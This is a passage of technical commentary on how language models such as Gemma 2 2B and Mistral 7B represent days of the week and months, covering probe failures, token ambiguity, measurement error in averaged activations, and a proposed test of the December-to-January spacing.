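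Token ambiguity explains a few cases well. "May" was out of place in Gemma 2 2B until the context made its meaning clear, and the failures on "V" and "X" make sense because both are also letters. Ambiguity doesn't explain the last-digit probe's other failures well, because the probe got the ambiguous "May" and "March" right but failed on "January", "December" and "Sunday", which have only one common meaning. "Sun" is ambiguous in a way that "Sunday" isn't, so researchers should test the day prefixes separately from the full names.

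Measurement error could explain much of the uneven spacing. If the scatter is as large as Gupta and colleagues found in natural text, an average over seven unrelated sentences for each day would typically be off by 0.25 ring radii, more than a quarter of the distance between neighbouring days. Using the same seven sentences for every day would shift all the days together and reduce the error in their relative positions to about 0.09 radii.

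More data wouldn't remove the problem if the sentences differ systematically between days. Sentences about Sunday may mention church more often and those about Monday may mention work, so the averages would partly reflect those words. Putting all seven days into every sentence, as Gupta and colleagues did, avoids this.

When a feature fails, the main check is to try a different probe, and the failures on January and December disappeared with a mod 12 probe. A failure to steer from March to January may also reflect the greater-than bias rather than a break in how the model represents the year.

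Months are a cleaner test of the spacing than weekdays because December and January are at opposite ends of the list but in the same season. The gap between them should be wide if the model represents the months as a list with an end, and narrow if the spacing reflects the seasons. The "winter" tokens between December and January in Mistral 7B suggest that the months connect across the new year, but they don't show how wide the gap is. Researchers could measure it by putting all twelve months in the same sentences, averaging the activations for each month, and comparing the distance from December to January with the other eleven steps in the full activation space.
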